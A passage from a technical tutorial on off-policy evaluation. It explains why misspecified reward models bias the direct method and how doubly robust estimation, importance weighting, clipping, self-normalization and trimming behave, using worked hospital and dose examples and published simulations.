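| Dose | Share under logging policy | Share under target policy | True success rate | Ordinary fit | Fit reweighted toward target |
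|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| High | 10% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Target policy's value | | | 0.70 | 0.764 | 0.70 |

The ordinary fit is off by 0.04 at the low dose, which appears in half of the records, and by 0.20 at the high dose, which appears in only a tenth. The target policy mostly uses the high dose, so the direct method overstates the policy's value by 0.064. Choosing doses by the model's predictions would also give everyone the high dose, although the medium dose is better.

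In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) study how bad this can get. They assume that some function in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere, and that no case is more than C times as common under the new distribution as in the training data. With unlimited data, the squared error of least squares under the new distribution can be as large as C × ε², even though some function in the class has a squared error of at most ε² everywhere.

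Their construction uses two functions. With ε = 0.05 and C = 25, one function is off by 0.05 for every case, and the other is exact for 96% of the logged cases and off by 0.25 for the remaining 4%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025 on the logged cases, so a tiny change is enough to make least squares select the function with the concentrated errors. Predictions for a target policy that produces only cases from that 4% would then be off by 0.25.

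Random logging does not remove this problem. In the classification experiment by Dudík and colleagues, the linear model was biased even though actions were logged at random. The target policy was a trained classifier, which chooses its action according to the case, and its choices probably coincided with the linear model's errors.

In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) define a regression of any type as misspecified if the quantity being estimated changes when the distribution of the inputs changes. An analyst can therefore check for a wrong functional form by refitting the model with more weight on some inputs and seeing whether the predictions move by more than chance would explain. In the dose example they move a great deal, as the last two columns show. This check cannot reveal a missing variable, however. In the hospital example, new weights that depended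 only on the model's inputs would not move the predictions at all, because 58% of the treated patients recovered however much weight the treated patients get.

It can also miss a misspecified model if the data cover only a narrow range. As Buja and colleagues point out, almost any function looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a model may appear well specified until evaluating a new policy requires predictions outside that range.

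### Reweighting the regression toward the target policy

If the target policy is known before fitting, the analyst can ask for accuracy where that policy acts. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, do this by multiplying each squared error by its importance weight and minimizing

(1/n) Σ_i w_i ( r_i − f(s_i,a_i) )².

If the weights are correct and overlap holds, the weighted fit converges to the function closest to the truth over the target policy's states and actions instead of the logged ones. In the dose example, the weights are 0.2 for low doses, 1 for medium and 5 for high. The fitted line becomes flat at 0.70, which equals the target policy's value.

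This happens because the model has an intercept. At the minimum, moving the whole line slightly up or down cannot reduce the weighted error, so the weighted errors must average to zero. The weights turn averages over the logged actions into averages over the target policy's actions, so the model's average prediction for the target policy equals the policy's true value, even if every individual prediction is wrong. The flat line is unreliable for other policies, though. It would give 0.70 to a policy that always uses the medium dose, whose true value is 0.80.

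The same method can correct the estimate in the hospital example, but only if the weights account for severity. To evaluate treating everyone, the analyst gives each treated mild case a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each treated severe case a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted recovery rate among treated patients is then (100 × 5 × 0.9 + 400 × 1.25 × 0.5)/1,000 = 0.70. If the analyst estimates the treatment probability without knowing severity, every treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the estimate remains 0.58.

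Reweighting also makes the estimate less stable. In the dose example, 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 342 unweighted ones. According to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), when the weights must be estimated, the correction can be fragile and sensitive to the estimation method, even if the two distributions differ only slightly.

Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, tested reweighting on advertising systems that do not record action probabilities, because auctions, filters and business rules all affect which ad appears. They trained a classifier to tell which policy had produced a user-ad pair, and used its output to estimate the weights. To compare several candidate policies, they fitted one reward model with weights that targeted an equal mixture of them.

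In a simulation with 10,000 users and 1,000 ads, this reduced the direct method's average error from 7.20% to 2.65% of the true value when overlap was low. When overlap was high, the error rose slightly, from 1.59% to 1.86%. On production traffic, where an online experiment had measured each policy's real click rate, the error fell only from 14.10% to 11.56%. Fitting a separate model for each candidate left an error of 12.43%, although in theory that should bring the average error close to zero. Imperfect weights, the cap on large weights, and incomplete fitting could all have contributed. However, doubly robust estimates based on the same kind of weights had errors of only about 2%, which suggests that the weights contained most of the information needed and the fitted models did not fully use it.

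Reweighting is not possible if the target policy is not known in advance. Amortila and colleagues instead compare each function in the class with every other one, counting only the cases where the two differ by more than a set threshold. This prevents a function from making up for large errors in one region with tiny improvements everywhere else. With unlimited data, the method's squared error is at most a constant multiple of ε², regardless of C. The guarantee still requires the class to contain a function that is close to the truth everywhere, and a class that omits an important variable does not contain one.

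### Why low held-out error is not enough

Analysts usually judge a reward model by its error on records held out from fitting. The same logging policy produced these records, so they test the model on the old policy's actions. Malmir and colleagues make this point about standard advertising measures such as log-loss, which scores predicted click probabilities. A model can score well on these measures and still mispredict how often users would click on the ads a new policy would choose.

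In the hospital example, choosing the model with the lower held-out error would mean choosing the worse value estimates. The blind model's mean squared error on held-out patients is about 0.231, the lowest possible without severity. Its predictions are also perfectly calibrated, since 58% of the treated patients and 68% of the untreated ones recover. A cruder model that also ignores treatment and predicts 0.63 for everyone has a slightly higher error of 0.233, but its value estimates are closer to the truth for both policies. The true value of treating everyone is 0.70, which the cruder model estimates as 0.63 and the blind model as 0.58. The true value of treating no one is 0.50, which they estimate as 0.63 and 0.68, respectively.

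The dose example shows that a misfit may barely affect held-out error. If the outcome is success or failure, even a perfect model would have a held-out squared error of 0.211, because individual results are unpredictable. The straight line's error is 0.220, about 4% higher. An analyst who doesn't know the perfect model's error has no reason to find 0.220 suspicious. The reweighted line, which gives the right value for the target policy, has a higher error on the same records, at 0.236.

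There is a mathematical link between the two kinds of error, but it is loose. If the largest importance weight is C, the bias satisfies

|Bias| ≤ √( C × E_b[ (r̂(s,a) − r(s,a))² ] ).

For the straight line, C is 5 and the mean squared distance from the true function is 0.0088, so the bound is 0.21, more than three times the actual bias of 0.064. The analyst also cannot estimate the 0.0088 from the held-out error, which is mostly noise in the outcomes. If the action probabilities are correct, a more direct check is to multiply each held-out error, r_i − r̂(s_i,a_i), by its importance weight and average the results, keeping the signs. In the dose example this average approaches −0.064, exactly the amount needed to correct the estimate.

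## Correct the estimate with recorded action probabilities

The doubly robust estimator includes this correction in its formula. In the dose example, it gives 0.764 − 0.064 = 0.70, the true value. With correct action probabilities, the estimate is right on average for any reward model, but a poor model makes it less precise.

### Why the correction works

Take one state s. The logging policy chooses action a with probability π_b(a|s), so the average correction in that state is

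Σ_a π_b(a|s) × [ π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s) ] × ( r(s,a) − r̂(s,a) ) = Σ_a π_e(a|s) ( r(s,a) − r̂(s,a) ).

The direct method contributes Σ_a π_e(a|s) r̂(s,a). Adding the two terms cancels r̂ and leaves Σ_a π_e(a|s) r(s,a), the target policy's true mean reward in that state. Averaging over states gives V(π_e), so the estimator is unbiased for any r̂.

The proof relies on three conditions. The recorded probabilities must be correct, or π_b does not cancel. The policies must overlap, because an action that the logging policy never takes adds nothing to the sum on the left. The analyst must also fit r̂ on separate data, so that it can be treated as a fixed function. A model fitted to the same records could match every outcome exactly, which would make the correction zero.

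The state s must also include everything that influenced both the logged action and the reward, although the reward model need not use any of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same result for several decisions. The estimate is unbiased even if Q̂ is inaccurate, as long as the weights are correct and known and Q̂ is fitted independently.

These conditions are easiest to meet when software assigned the actions at random. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), a study of decisions with delayed feedback, uses the log of a nearly uniform randomized test, so the probabilities are known by design. Its main results use the doubly robust estimator rather than the direct method, which would make them depend on a model of the reward.

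### The hospital example

Suppose that software made the hospital's treatment decisions at random, treating 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, and stored the probability each time. The reward model still omits severity and predicts a recovery rate of 0.58 for every treated patient. To evaluate treating everyone, the analyst computes the weighted errors of the treated patients:

| Treated patients | Number | Weight | Recovery rate minus 0.58 | Contribution to the sum |
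|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 0.32 | 160 |
| Severe | 400 | 1.25 | −0.08 | −40 |
| All | 500 | | | 120 |

Dividing by all 1,000 patients gives a correction of 0.12, which raises the estimate from 0.58 to the true value, 0.70. For treating no one, the same calculation gives 0.68 − 0.18 = 0.50, which is also correct, so the two policies are now in the right order. The analyst didn't need to know any patient's severity, because the recorded probabilities already reflected it.

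### What a poor reward model costs

A reward model's errors no longer bias the estimate, but they add to its variance. Suppose that the target policy always takes an action that the logging policy takes 5% of the time, and that the reward model is too high by Δ for every patient. The correction for a patient is then −20Δ with probability 0.05 and zero otherwise, apart from noise in the outcomes. Its mean is −Δ, as it should be, and its variance is

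0.05 × (20Δ)² − Δ² = 19Δ².

With 1,000 records, an error of Δ = 0.1 contributes a standard error of √(19 × 0.01/1,000), or about 0.014. An error of 0.4 contributes about 0.055.

Dudík and colleagues derived the general formula for a target policy that always takes the same action in a given state. With correct probabilities, the variance of the estimate is 1/n times the sum of three terms:

Var_s[ r(s,a) ] + E_s[ σ²(s,a) / π_b(a|s) ] + E_s[ ( (1 − π_b(a|s)) / π_b(a|s) ) × Δ(s,a)² ].

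In this formula, a is the target policy's action in state s, σ² is the variance of individual rewards around their mean, and Δ is r̂ − r. The first term comes from variation in which patients arrive. The second comes from unpredictable outcomes, and a better reward model does not reduce it. If the rare action succeeds half the time for every patient, this second term alone gives a standard error of 0.071 with 1,000 records. A model error of 0.1 raises the standard error only to 0.072, but an error of 0.4 raises it to 0.090.

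Importance sampling is the doubly robust estimator with r̂ set to zero everywhere, so the model's error equals the reward. In the same example, importance sampling has a standard error of 0.099, slightly higher than with the poor model. But a poor model can also increase the standard error. If the action succeeds only 10% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the standard error is 0.070 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.045 for importance sampling.

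Kallus and Uehara (2019) propose a remedy for this in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. After fitting the reward model, the analyst replaces r̂ with ζ₁ + ζ₂r̂ and chooses ζ₁ and ζ₂ to minimize the estimated variance. Setting both to zero gives importance sampling, and setting ζ₁ = 0 and ζ₂ = 1 gives the ordinary doubly robust estimator. With enough data, the result is therefore at least as accurate as either one, whether or not the reward model is well specified. This safeguard adds only two numbers to estimate.

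### Fitting the reward model to minimize variance

An analyst can also aim for low variance when fitting the reward model itself. Farajtabar and colleagues call this approach More Robust Doubly Robust estimation. For a target policy that always takes the same action in a given state, they use only the records in which the logged action matches the target policy's, and minimize

(1/n) Σ_i [ (1 − π_b(a_i|s_i)) / π_b(a_i|s_i)² ] × ( r_i − f(s_i,a_i) )².

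Importance-weighted regression multiplies these squared errors by 1/π_b instead. The new weights rise much faster than 1/π_b as the action becomes rarer, because an error on a rare action adds more variance to the final estimate. If the target policy randomizes, the objective is more complicated but still easy to minimize for a linear model.

The hospital example shows how different the fits can be. For treating everyone, a mild case has a weight of 0.8/0.2² = 20 and a severe case 0.2/0.8² ≈ 0.31, so each treated mild case counts 64 times as much as a treated severe one. In the table, each model comes from a separate large dataset, and the last column is the standard error of the doubly robust estimate from 1,000 further records:

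| Reward model | Prediction for treated patients | Direct method's estimate | Doubly robust estimate, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (importance sampling) | 0 | | 0.70 | 0.0455 |
| Ordinary regression without severity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.0250 |
| Importance-weighted regression without severity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.0225 |
| More Robust Doubly Robust without severity | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.0210 |
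| Ordinary regression with severity | 0.90 mild, 0.50 severe | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.0205 |

The variance-minimizing model predicts 0.88, close to the recovery rate of treated mild cases, which have large weights. It gives nearly the same precision as a model that includes severity. On its own, though, it is worse than the other models, and the direct method would overstate the policy's value by 0.18 if it used these predictions. An analyst should therefore use such a model only with the correction.

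The choice of method matters when the reward model is misspecified and the logging probabilities vary. It makes no difference if the logging policy took all the matching actions with the same probability, because every record then has the same weight. It also makes little difference with plentiful data if the model can represent the true reward function, since all the fits then approach that function.

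The evidence that it helps in practice is mixed. Farajtabar and colleagues tested it on the nine classification datasets that Dudík and colleagues had used, and it usually had the smallest error. On a dataset of handwritten digits, with the logging policy that differed most from the target, its RMSE was 0.019, compared with 0.044 for the doubly robust estimator with importance-weighted regression, 0.061 for the doubly robust estimator with ordinary regression, and 0.564 for the direct method.

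Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, also used nine public classification datasets but reached a different conclusion. They compared ways of fitting the reward model for the doubly robust estimator across 108 conditions. Importance-weighted regression was statistically as good as the best method in 90 conditions, ordinary regression in 86, and the variance-minimizing fit in 65. The variance-minimizing fit was never better than all the others.

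One likely reason is that extreme weights make the fit noisy. In the hospital example, the 500 treated patients would carry about as much information as 113 equally weighted ones. The method minimizes variance for a given model class in large samples, but that advantage can disappear when the analyst estimates the model from few informative records. It seems sensible to compare the method's estimated standard error with those from ordinary and importance-weighted regression.

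### Clipping the weights

Analysts often clip large weights, which means replacing w with ŵ = min(w, λ) for some cap λ. This reduces the variance but reintroduces some of the reward model's bias. As Su and colleagues show, the bias of the clipped doubly robust estimator is exactly

E_b[ ( ŵ − w ) ( r − r̂(s,a) ) ].

Capping the weights at zero removes the correction and leaves the direct method, and a very high cap leaves the ordinary doubly robust estimator. If the reward model is correct, clipping adds no bias. Otherwise, the bias depends on the model's errors in the cases with large weights, where few records are available to check the model.

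If the hospital caps the weights at 2.5, the weight of treated mild cases halves, so the correction falls from 0.12 to 0.04 and the estimate becomes 0.62. The standard error drops from 0.025 to 0.017, but the cap introduces a bias of −0.08, which is much larger than this reduction and will not shrink with more records. The cap would lower the RMSE only with fewer than about 55 records. It would harm importance sampling even more, lowering that estimate to 0.475, because without a reward model the cap removes part of the reward itself.

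Su and colleagues estimate the squared bias and variance for several candidate caps and choose the cap with the smallest sum. They also propose a smoother alternative, ŵ = λw/(w² + λ), which reduces the largest weights the most. With λ = 25, a weight of 5 becomes 2.5 and a weight of 50 becomes about 0.5. When they used ordinary regression for the reward model and the best λ for each method, clipping was significantly better in 58 of 108 conditions and the smooth version in 28, so they recommend considering both.

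For long sequences of decisions, *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) caps a different ratio, that of how often the target policy visits a state to how often the logging policy does. The paper proves that suitable caps can stabilize the estimate and leave no bias in the limit if the square of this ratio has a finite average under the logging policy. The theorem also requires reasonably accurate estimates of both the ratio and Q, so it offers little reassurance when the model is badly misspecified.

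### Self-normalizing the weights

Another way to limit the effect of large weights is to divide by their sum instead of by n:

V̂_SN = Σ_i w_i r_i / Σ_i w_i.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, proposed dividing by the sum of the weights when learning policies from logged data. The method is also common in evaluation. In the hospital example, the 100 treated mild cases represent all 500 mild cases. If the software happened to treat 120 mild cases, importance sampling would count them as 600. With the usual recovery rates, it would estimate the value of treating everyone as 0.79. The weights would sum to 1,100, and dividing by that sum would give 0.72, much closer to the true value of 0.70.

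A self-normalized estimate always lies between the smallest and largest rewards in the records, while importance sampling and doubly robust estimates can fall outside that range. Its bias is usually small and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records, whereas the bias from a fixed cap on the weights doesn't shrink as records are added. In the hospital example, the self-normalized estimate has a bias of about −0.0004 with 1,000 records.

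Self-normalization is closely related to using a very simple reward model. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the estimator

β + (1/n) Σ_i w_i ( r_i − β ),

which is the doubly robust estimator with the same prediction, β, for every case. In large samples, self-normalization is equivalent to setting β to the target policy's true value. This is usually not the best choice. The variance is lowest at β = Cov(w, wr)/Var(w), which is 0.88 in the hospital example, the same prediction that More Robust Doubly Robust estimation gave. Using it would reduce the standard error from 0.0225 to 0.0210.

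Estimating the best β from the same records introduces a bias of order 1/n, as self-normalization does. Jeunen and Gupta note that an analyst can remove this bias by estimating β on one part of the data and the value on another, then swapping the parts and averaging the results. Self-normalization remains a convenient default for very small samples.

The doubly robust estimator can also use self-normalized weights in its correction. According to Kallus and Uehara, this prevents the most extreme results but still allows estimates of up to twice the maximum possible reward. Self-normalization does not fix a lack of overlap. If only three records have substantial weight, the estimate will look plausible but depend almost entirely on those three.

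### A simulation with poor overlap

In *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) examined how the estimator performs when overlap is poor. They estimated an average treatment effect, which is the value of treating everyone minus the value of treating no one. Each simulated patient had three continuous and three binary characteristics, which affected both the chance of treatment and the outcome. Treatment added 1 to every patient's outcome, so the true effect was 1.

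They varied the share of patients treated (about 40% or 10%) and the strength of the link between the characteristics and treatment. A stronger link gave poorer overlap. For each combination they generated 10,000 datasets, with 500 patients each in the main results. They misspecified the reward model, the model of the treatment probabilities, or both, by using the square of one characteristic instead of the characteristic itself. Trimming at 0.05 meant discarding patients with an estimated treatment probability below 0.05 or above 0.95.

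The following table gives the RMSE, with the bias in parentheses, when 40% of patients are treated and overlap is poor. Outcome regression is the direct method. Overlap weighting gives the most weight to patients who could easily have received either treatment.

| Estimator | Both models right | Only probabilities wrong | Only reward model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, untrimmed | 0.47 (0.00) | 0.24 (0.00) | 2.11 (−0.07) | 1.07 (−0.98) |
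| Doubly robust, trimmed at 0.05 | 0.16 (0.00) | 0.16 (0.00) | 0.19 (−0.02) | 0.86 (−0.84) |
| Importance sampling, untrimmed | 1.04 (−0.37) | 1.22 (−1.06) | 1.04 (−0.37) | 1.22 (−1.06) |
| Importance sampling, trimmed at 0.05 | 0.20 (−0.01) | 0.81 (−0.78) | 0.20 (−0.01) | 0.81 (−0.78) |
| Outcome regression | 0.14 (0.00) | 0.14 (0.00) | 1.09 (−1.08) | 1.09 (−1.08) |
| Overlap weighting | 0.14 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.74) | 0.14 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.74) |

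With only the reward model wrong, the untrimmed doubly robust estimator had an RMSE of 2.11, about twice the true effect and nearly twice the RMSE of outcome regression. Its bias was only −0.07, so almost all of its error was variance, which more data would reduce. Outcome regression's error was almost all bias and would remain. Trimming reduced the doubly robust estimator's RMSE to 0.19.

Most of the error came from the 10% of patients with the most extreme estimated probabilities. Their average absolute error was 5.08, compared with 0.16 for the middle half of patients. The figure of 2.11 is somewhat uncertain, since Yang and colleagues report that the untrimmed results under poor overlap changed moderately with the random seed, even with 10,000 datasets.

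The other combinations show how much depends on overlap. The second column gives the share of patients whose true treatment probability was below 0.05 or above 0.95, and the remaining columns give the RMSE:

| Treated, link to characteristics | Extreme probabilities | Reward model wrong: untrimmed | Reward model wrong: trimmed | Reward model wrong: outcome regression | Both wrong: untrimmed | Both wrong: trimmed |
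|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, weak | 0% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 40%, strong | 36% | 2.11 | 0.19 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| 10%, weak | 36% | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 10%, strong | 68% | 4.06 | 0.26 | 1.13 | 1.48 | 0.47 |

With good overlap, the doubly robust correction reduced error to about a third of outcome regression's. When both the reward model and the action probabilities were wrong, the untrimmed estimator sometimes had a lower RMSE than when only the reward model was wrong, because the wrong probabilities happened to be less extreme. This advantage would not persist in larger samples, because most of the remaining error at 40% treated and poor overlap was bias.

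Yang and colleagues also omitted two of the characteristics. At 40% treated and poor overlap, trimming reduced the RMSE from 1.17 to 0.18 when they omitted the characteristics only from the reward model. When they omitted them from both models, trimming reduced the RMSE only from 1.05 to 1.00, and the bias was still −0.98.

The simulation estimated the treatment probabilities from the data, even when the model for those probabilities had the right form. Using recorded probabilities would remove the estimation error, but a patient with a 1% chance of treatment would still have a weight of 100. Yang and colleagues recommend checking overlap first and, if it is poor, considering a narrower group of patients. They also note that if the reward model is correct, the correction only adds variance. An evaluator can rarely be sure that the reward model is correct, so the added variance is not a strong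 reason to omit the correction when overlap is good.

### When trimming changes the population

Clipping reduces some of the weights but keeps every case, while trimming removes cases with extreme probabilities. The trimmed estimate therefore applies only to the cases that remain. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) notes that excluding cases this way redefines the quantity being estimated. Some medical papers use "trimming" for both procedures, so a reader may need to check which one the analyst used.

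Trimming could not change the true answer in the simulation by Yang and colleagues because the treatment effect was the same for everyone. In general, the difference it makes to an average effect is

share removed × ( effect among those kept − effect among those removed ).

The difference is therefore small if few cases are removed or if the two groups have similar effects. This applies to a comparison of two policies, but the value of a single policy can change even if the treatment effect is constant, because the remaining patients may be healthier. If the hospital removed all its severe cases, the value of treating everyone would rise from 0.70 to 0.90 because mild cases recover more often.

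*How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (Dorn, 2025) compares discarding patients with clipping in a well-known dataset on right heart catheterization, a procedure for monitoring seriously ill patients. A common rule is to remove patients with treatment probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, which discarded 18% of them. Among the remaining patients, the estimated increase in mortality from the procedure was 5.8 percentage points (standard error 1.7). Keeping everyone and clipping instead gave 6.1 points (standard error 1.8), which implies an increase of about 7.4 points among the discarded patients. Given these standard errors, the difference between the 5.8 and 6.1 point estimates could easily be due to chance.

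Yang and colleagues found a larger change in a registry of 1,060 patients who had surgery for uterine fibroids. They compared removing the uterus with removing only the fibroids. The doubly robust estimate of the difference in quality of life was 4.93 points without trimming, 4.95 with trimming at 0.05 and 3.73 with trimming at 0.1. They suggest the effect may differ between groups of patients. But the confidence intervals overlap widely and the true effect is unknown, so part of the change could also come from chance or model errors.

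Dorn recommends clipping at a threshold chosen from the treatment probabilities before looking at the outcomes, and comparing the result with the trimmed estimate. The comparison is a useful check, and clipping keeps the original population. But the guarantee for clipping requires the reward model to become accurate enough in the clipped cases as the data grow, and a misspecified model may not. If the only evidence about some patients is a handful of records with very large weights, an evaluator who doubts the reward model may do better to trim and state which patients the estimate leaves out.

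## Check whether the action probabilities share the blind spot

A hospital that has to estimate its clinicians' action probabilities usually does so from the same data columns it used to fit the reward model. If both models are wrong, the doubly robust correction may not improve the estimate and can even make it worse.

### How the two errors multiply

Let π̂_b(a|s) be the estimated action probability. The logging policy takes action a with probability π_b(a|s), but the analyst divides by π̂_b(a|s), so the two no longer cancel. With unlimited data, the average correction in state s is

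Σ_a π_e(a|s) × [ π_b(a|s) / π̂_b(a|s) ] × ( r(s,a) − r̂(s,a) ).

The direct method's error in that state is Σ_a π_e(a|s) ( r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) ). Adding the two and averaging over states gives the bias of the doubly robust estimator:

Bias = E_s [ Σ_a π_e(a|s) ( 1 − π_b(a|s)/π̂_b(a|s) ) ( r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) ) ].

Each term is the reward model's error times a multiplier that is zero when the estimated probability is right. Suppose that the true probability of an action is 0.2 and the reward model is too high by 0.1:

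| Estimated probability | Multiplier | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.075 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 0.05 | −3 | −0.30 |

If the estimated probability is too high, some of the error remains, but it does not grow. If the estimate is less than half the true probability, the error changes sign and grows. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) warns that the errors can compound in this way until the doubly robust estimator does worse than the direct method or importance sampling.

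The multiplication helps when both models are nearly right. An estimated probability of 0.22 would reduce the reward error of 0.1 to about 0.009. The total bias is harder to predict, because positive and negative reward errors may cancel in the direct method but not once each is multiplied by a different factor.

### Two models without severity

In the hospital example, leaving severity out of the probability model gives every treated patient a weight of 2. The correction for the policy of treating everyone is then:

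| Treated patients | Number | Weight | Recovery rate minus 0.58 | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 2 | 0.32 | 64 |
| Severe | 400 | 2 | −0.08 | −64 |
| All | 500 | | | 0 |

The correction is zero, so the estimate stays at 0.58 instead of rising to 0.70. In the bias formula, the multiplier is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 for mild cases and 1 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.6 for severe ones. Multiplying the respective reward errors, −0.32 and 0.08, by these values gives −0.192 and −0.048, which average −0.12, the same as the direct method's bias.

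A flexible reward model fitted by least squares has errors that average to zero within every group of cases it can distinguish. If the analyst computes the weights from the same inputs, all cases in such a group that received the same action have the same weight, so the weighted errors also average to zero. Clipping the weights, normalizing them or collecting more records would not change this. An action-probability model that shares the reward model's blind spot is therefore not an independent safeguard.

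Agreement between estimators does not show that the estimate is correct either. Importance sampling with the estimated probabilities also gives 0.58, so all three standard methods give the same wrong answer. The same problem caused the bias that remained when Yang and colleagues omitted the same characteristics from both models.

If severity was recorded, adding it to either model brings the estimate to 0.70. The correction can also be nonzero if the target policy uses severity, because the weights then vary within the groups. For a policy that treats only severe cases, the doubly robust estimate is 0.662, compared with 0.63 for the direct method and a true value of 0.65.

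### Two slightly wrong models

Kang and Schafer (2007) ran the best-known test of what happens when both models are wrong, in *Demystifying Double Robustness*. They estimated a population's average outcome with about half of the outcomes missing. This is the same problem as using treated patients' outcomes to estimate the value of treating everyone.

In their simulation, four independent variables determined both the outcome and the chance of observing it. The true mean outcome was 210, but the mean among people with observed outcomes was 200. The analyst received distorted versions of the four variables, such as exp(z₁/2) in place of z₁, and fitted a linear model for the outcome and a logistic model for the probability of observing it. Both models looked trustworthy. In one sample the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and each wrong model's fitted values had a correlation of about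 0.9 with those of the correct model.

The distorted variables contained the same information as the originals, so the error was in the functional form, not a missing variable. The table gives the bias, with the RMSE in parentheses, over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people. The biases in the row for 25 groups, and the 0.06 in the doubly robust row, are calculated from the standardized biases that Kang and Schafer report.

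| Estimator | Both models right | Only probabilities wrong | Only reward model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method (ordinary regression) | 0.00 (1.17) | 0.00 (1.17) | −0.84 (1.72) | −0.84 (1.72) |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | −0.01 (1.81) | 5.05 (12.10) | −0.01 (1.81) | 5.05 (12.10) |
| The same, weighted to resemble only the missing cases | −0.03 (1.68) | 3.22 (7.29) | −0.03 (1.68) | 3.22 (7.29) |
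| Averages within 5 groups by probability | −1.08 (1.71) | −2.87 (3.19) | −1.08 (1.71) | −2.87 (3.19) |
| Averages within 25 groups by probability and predicted outcome | −0.27 (1.31) | −0.51 (1.38) | −0.45 (1.42) | −2.10 (2.53) |
| Doubly robust | 0.00 (1.17) | −0.02 (1.49) | 0.06 (1.75) | −21.03 (157.21) |
| Importance-weighted regression | 0.00 (1.17) | 0.00 (1.17) | 0.16 (1.35) | −2.99 (3.33) |
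| Regression with probability groups as inputs | 0.00 (1.17) | 0.00 (1.17) | −0.55 (1.41) | −1.49 (2.10) |
| Regression with inverse probability as an input | 0.00 (1.17) | −50.4 (1,593) | 0.59 (1.97) | −7,527 (about 230,000) |

The standard doubly robust estimator performed as expected from theory when one of its two models was correct. When both were wrong, it was far worse than the direct method (plain regression), and its RMSE rose from 12.96 with 200 people to 157.21 with 1,000. A few samples with enormous weights caused much of this error, but the estimator's median absolute error was also larger, at 5.32 against 1.15 for the direct method. No method that combined the two models beat the direct method when both models were wrong.

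### The replies

In their *Comment*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) attributed the poor results to a few very small estimated probabilities. Outcomes were rarely observed for people with certain characteristics, so regression had to extrapolate to them. The extrapolation happened to work in this simulation, but Tsiatis and Davidian noted that one could equally well construct a case where it fails. They also suggested a hybrid that uses the reward model alone where the estimated probability is below a threshold and the doubly robust formula elsewhere.

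Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in another *Comment*, constructed such a case. They repeated the simulation and then reversed it, so that the analyst saw only the outcomes that had been missing before. These are the biases and RMSEs with both models wrong and 1,000 people:

| Estimator | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | −0.83 (1.70) | 4.97 (5.16) |
| Doubly robust | −13.91 (83.9) | 3.07 (3.40) |
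| Importance-weighted regression | −2.98 (3.33) | 2.81 (3.14) |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | 4.81 (11.5) | 3.68 (3.97) |
| Plain importance sampling | 38.97 (204) | 0.39 (2.54) |

The direct method, which had been best, swapped places with plain importance sampling, which had been worst. The original figures for the weighted methods are also unstable. Two of the 1,000 samples gave doubly robust estimates of −2,213 and −175. In the first, the wrong probability model gave one person a weight of 17,068 instead of about 39. Without these two samples, the doubly robust estimator's standard deviation drops from 83 to about 30, still far above the direct method's 1.5.

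Robins and colleagues also pointed out that ordinary regression is doubly robust in a limited sense. Least squares makes the errors on the observed cases average to zero when they are weighted by any linear function of the inputs. If the correct weights are such a function, the direct method is unbiased even when the outcome model is wrong. The correction in the hospital example was zero for the same reason, since the weights were a function of the reward model's inputs, but those weights were not correct.

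In their *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer said they had expected to show the benefits of using two models, and that they did not recommend relying on regression uncritically. They explained that regression had done well because its errors canceled. It predicted too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends, in much the same pattern for observed and missing outcomes. Estimated probabilities cannot easily correct errors that follow a similar pattern in both groups.

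In the reversed simulation the patterns differed, and a plot of the regression's errors against the estimated probabilities revealed the problem. Kang and Schafer added terms that let the regression's prediction vary nonlinearly with the estimated probability, which lowered the direct method's RMSE from 5.16 to 2.77. The plot is an easy way to check for a wrong functional form, but it wouldn't reveal one in the hospital example, because every patient there has the same estimated probability.

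As another check, Robins and colleagues proposed fitting several probability models and several reward models and computing the doubly robust estimate for every pair. If a probability model is right, its estimates should agree across the reward models, apart from chance. Disagreement is therefore evidence against that probability model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right, because any set of flexible models that omit severity would agree on 0.58.

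### When two wrong models are better than one

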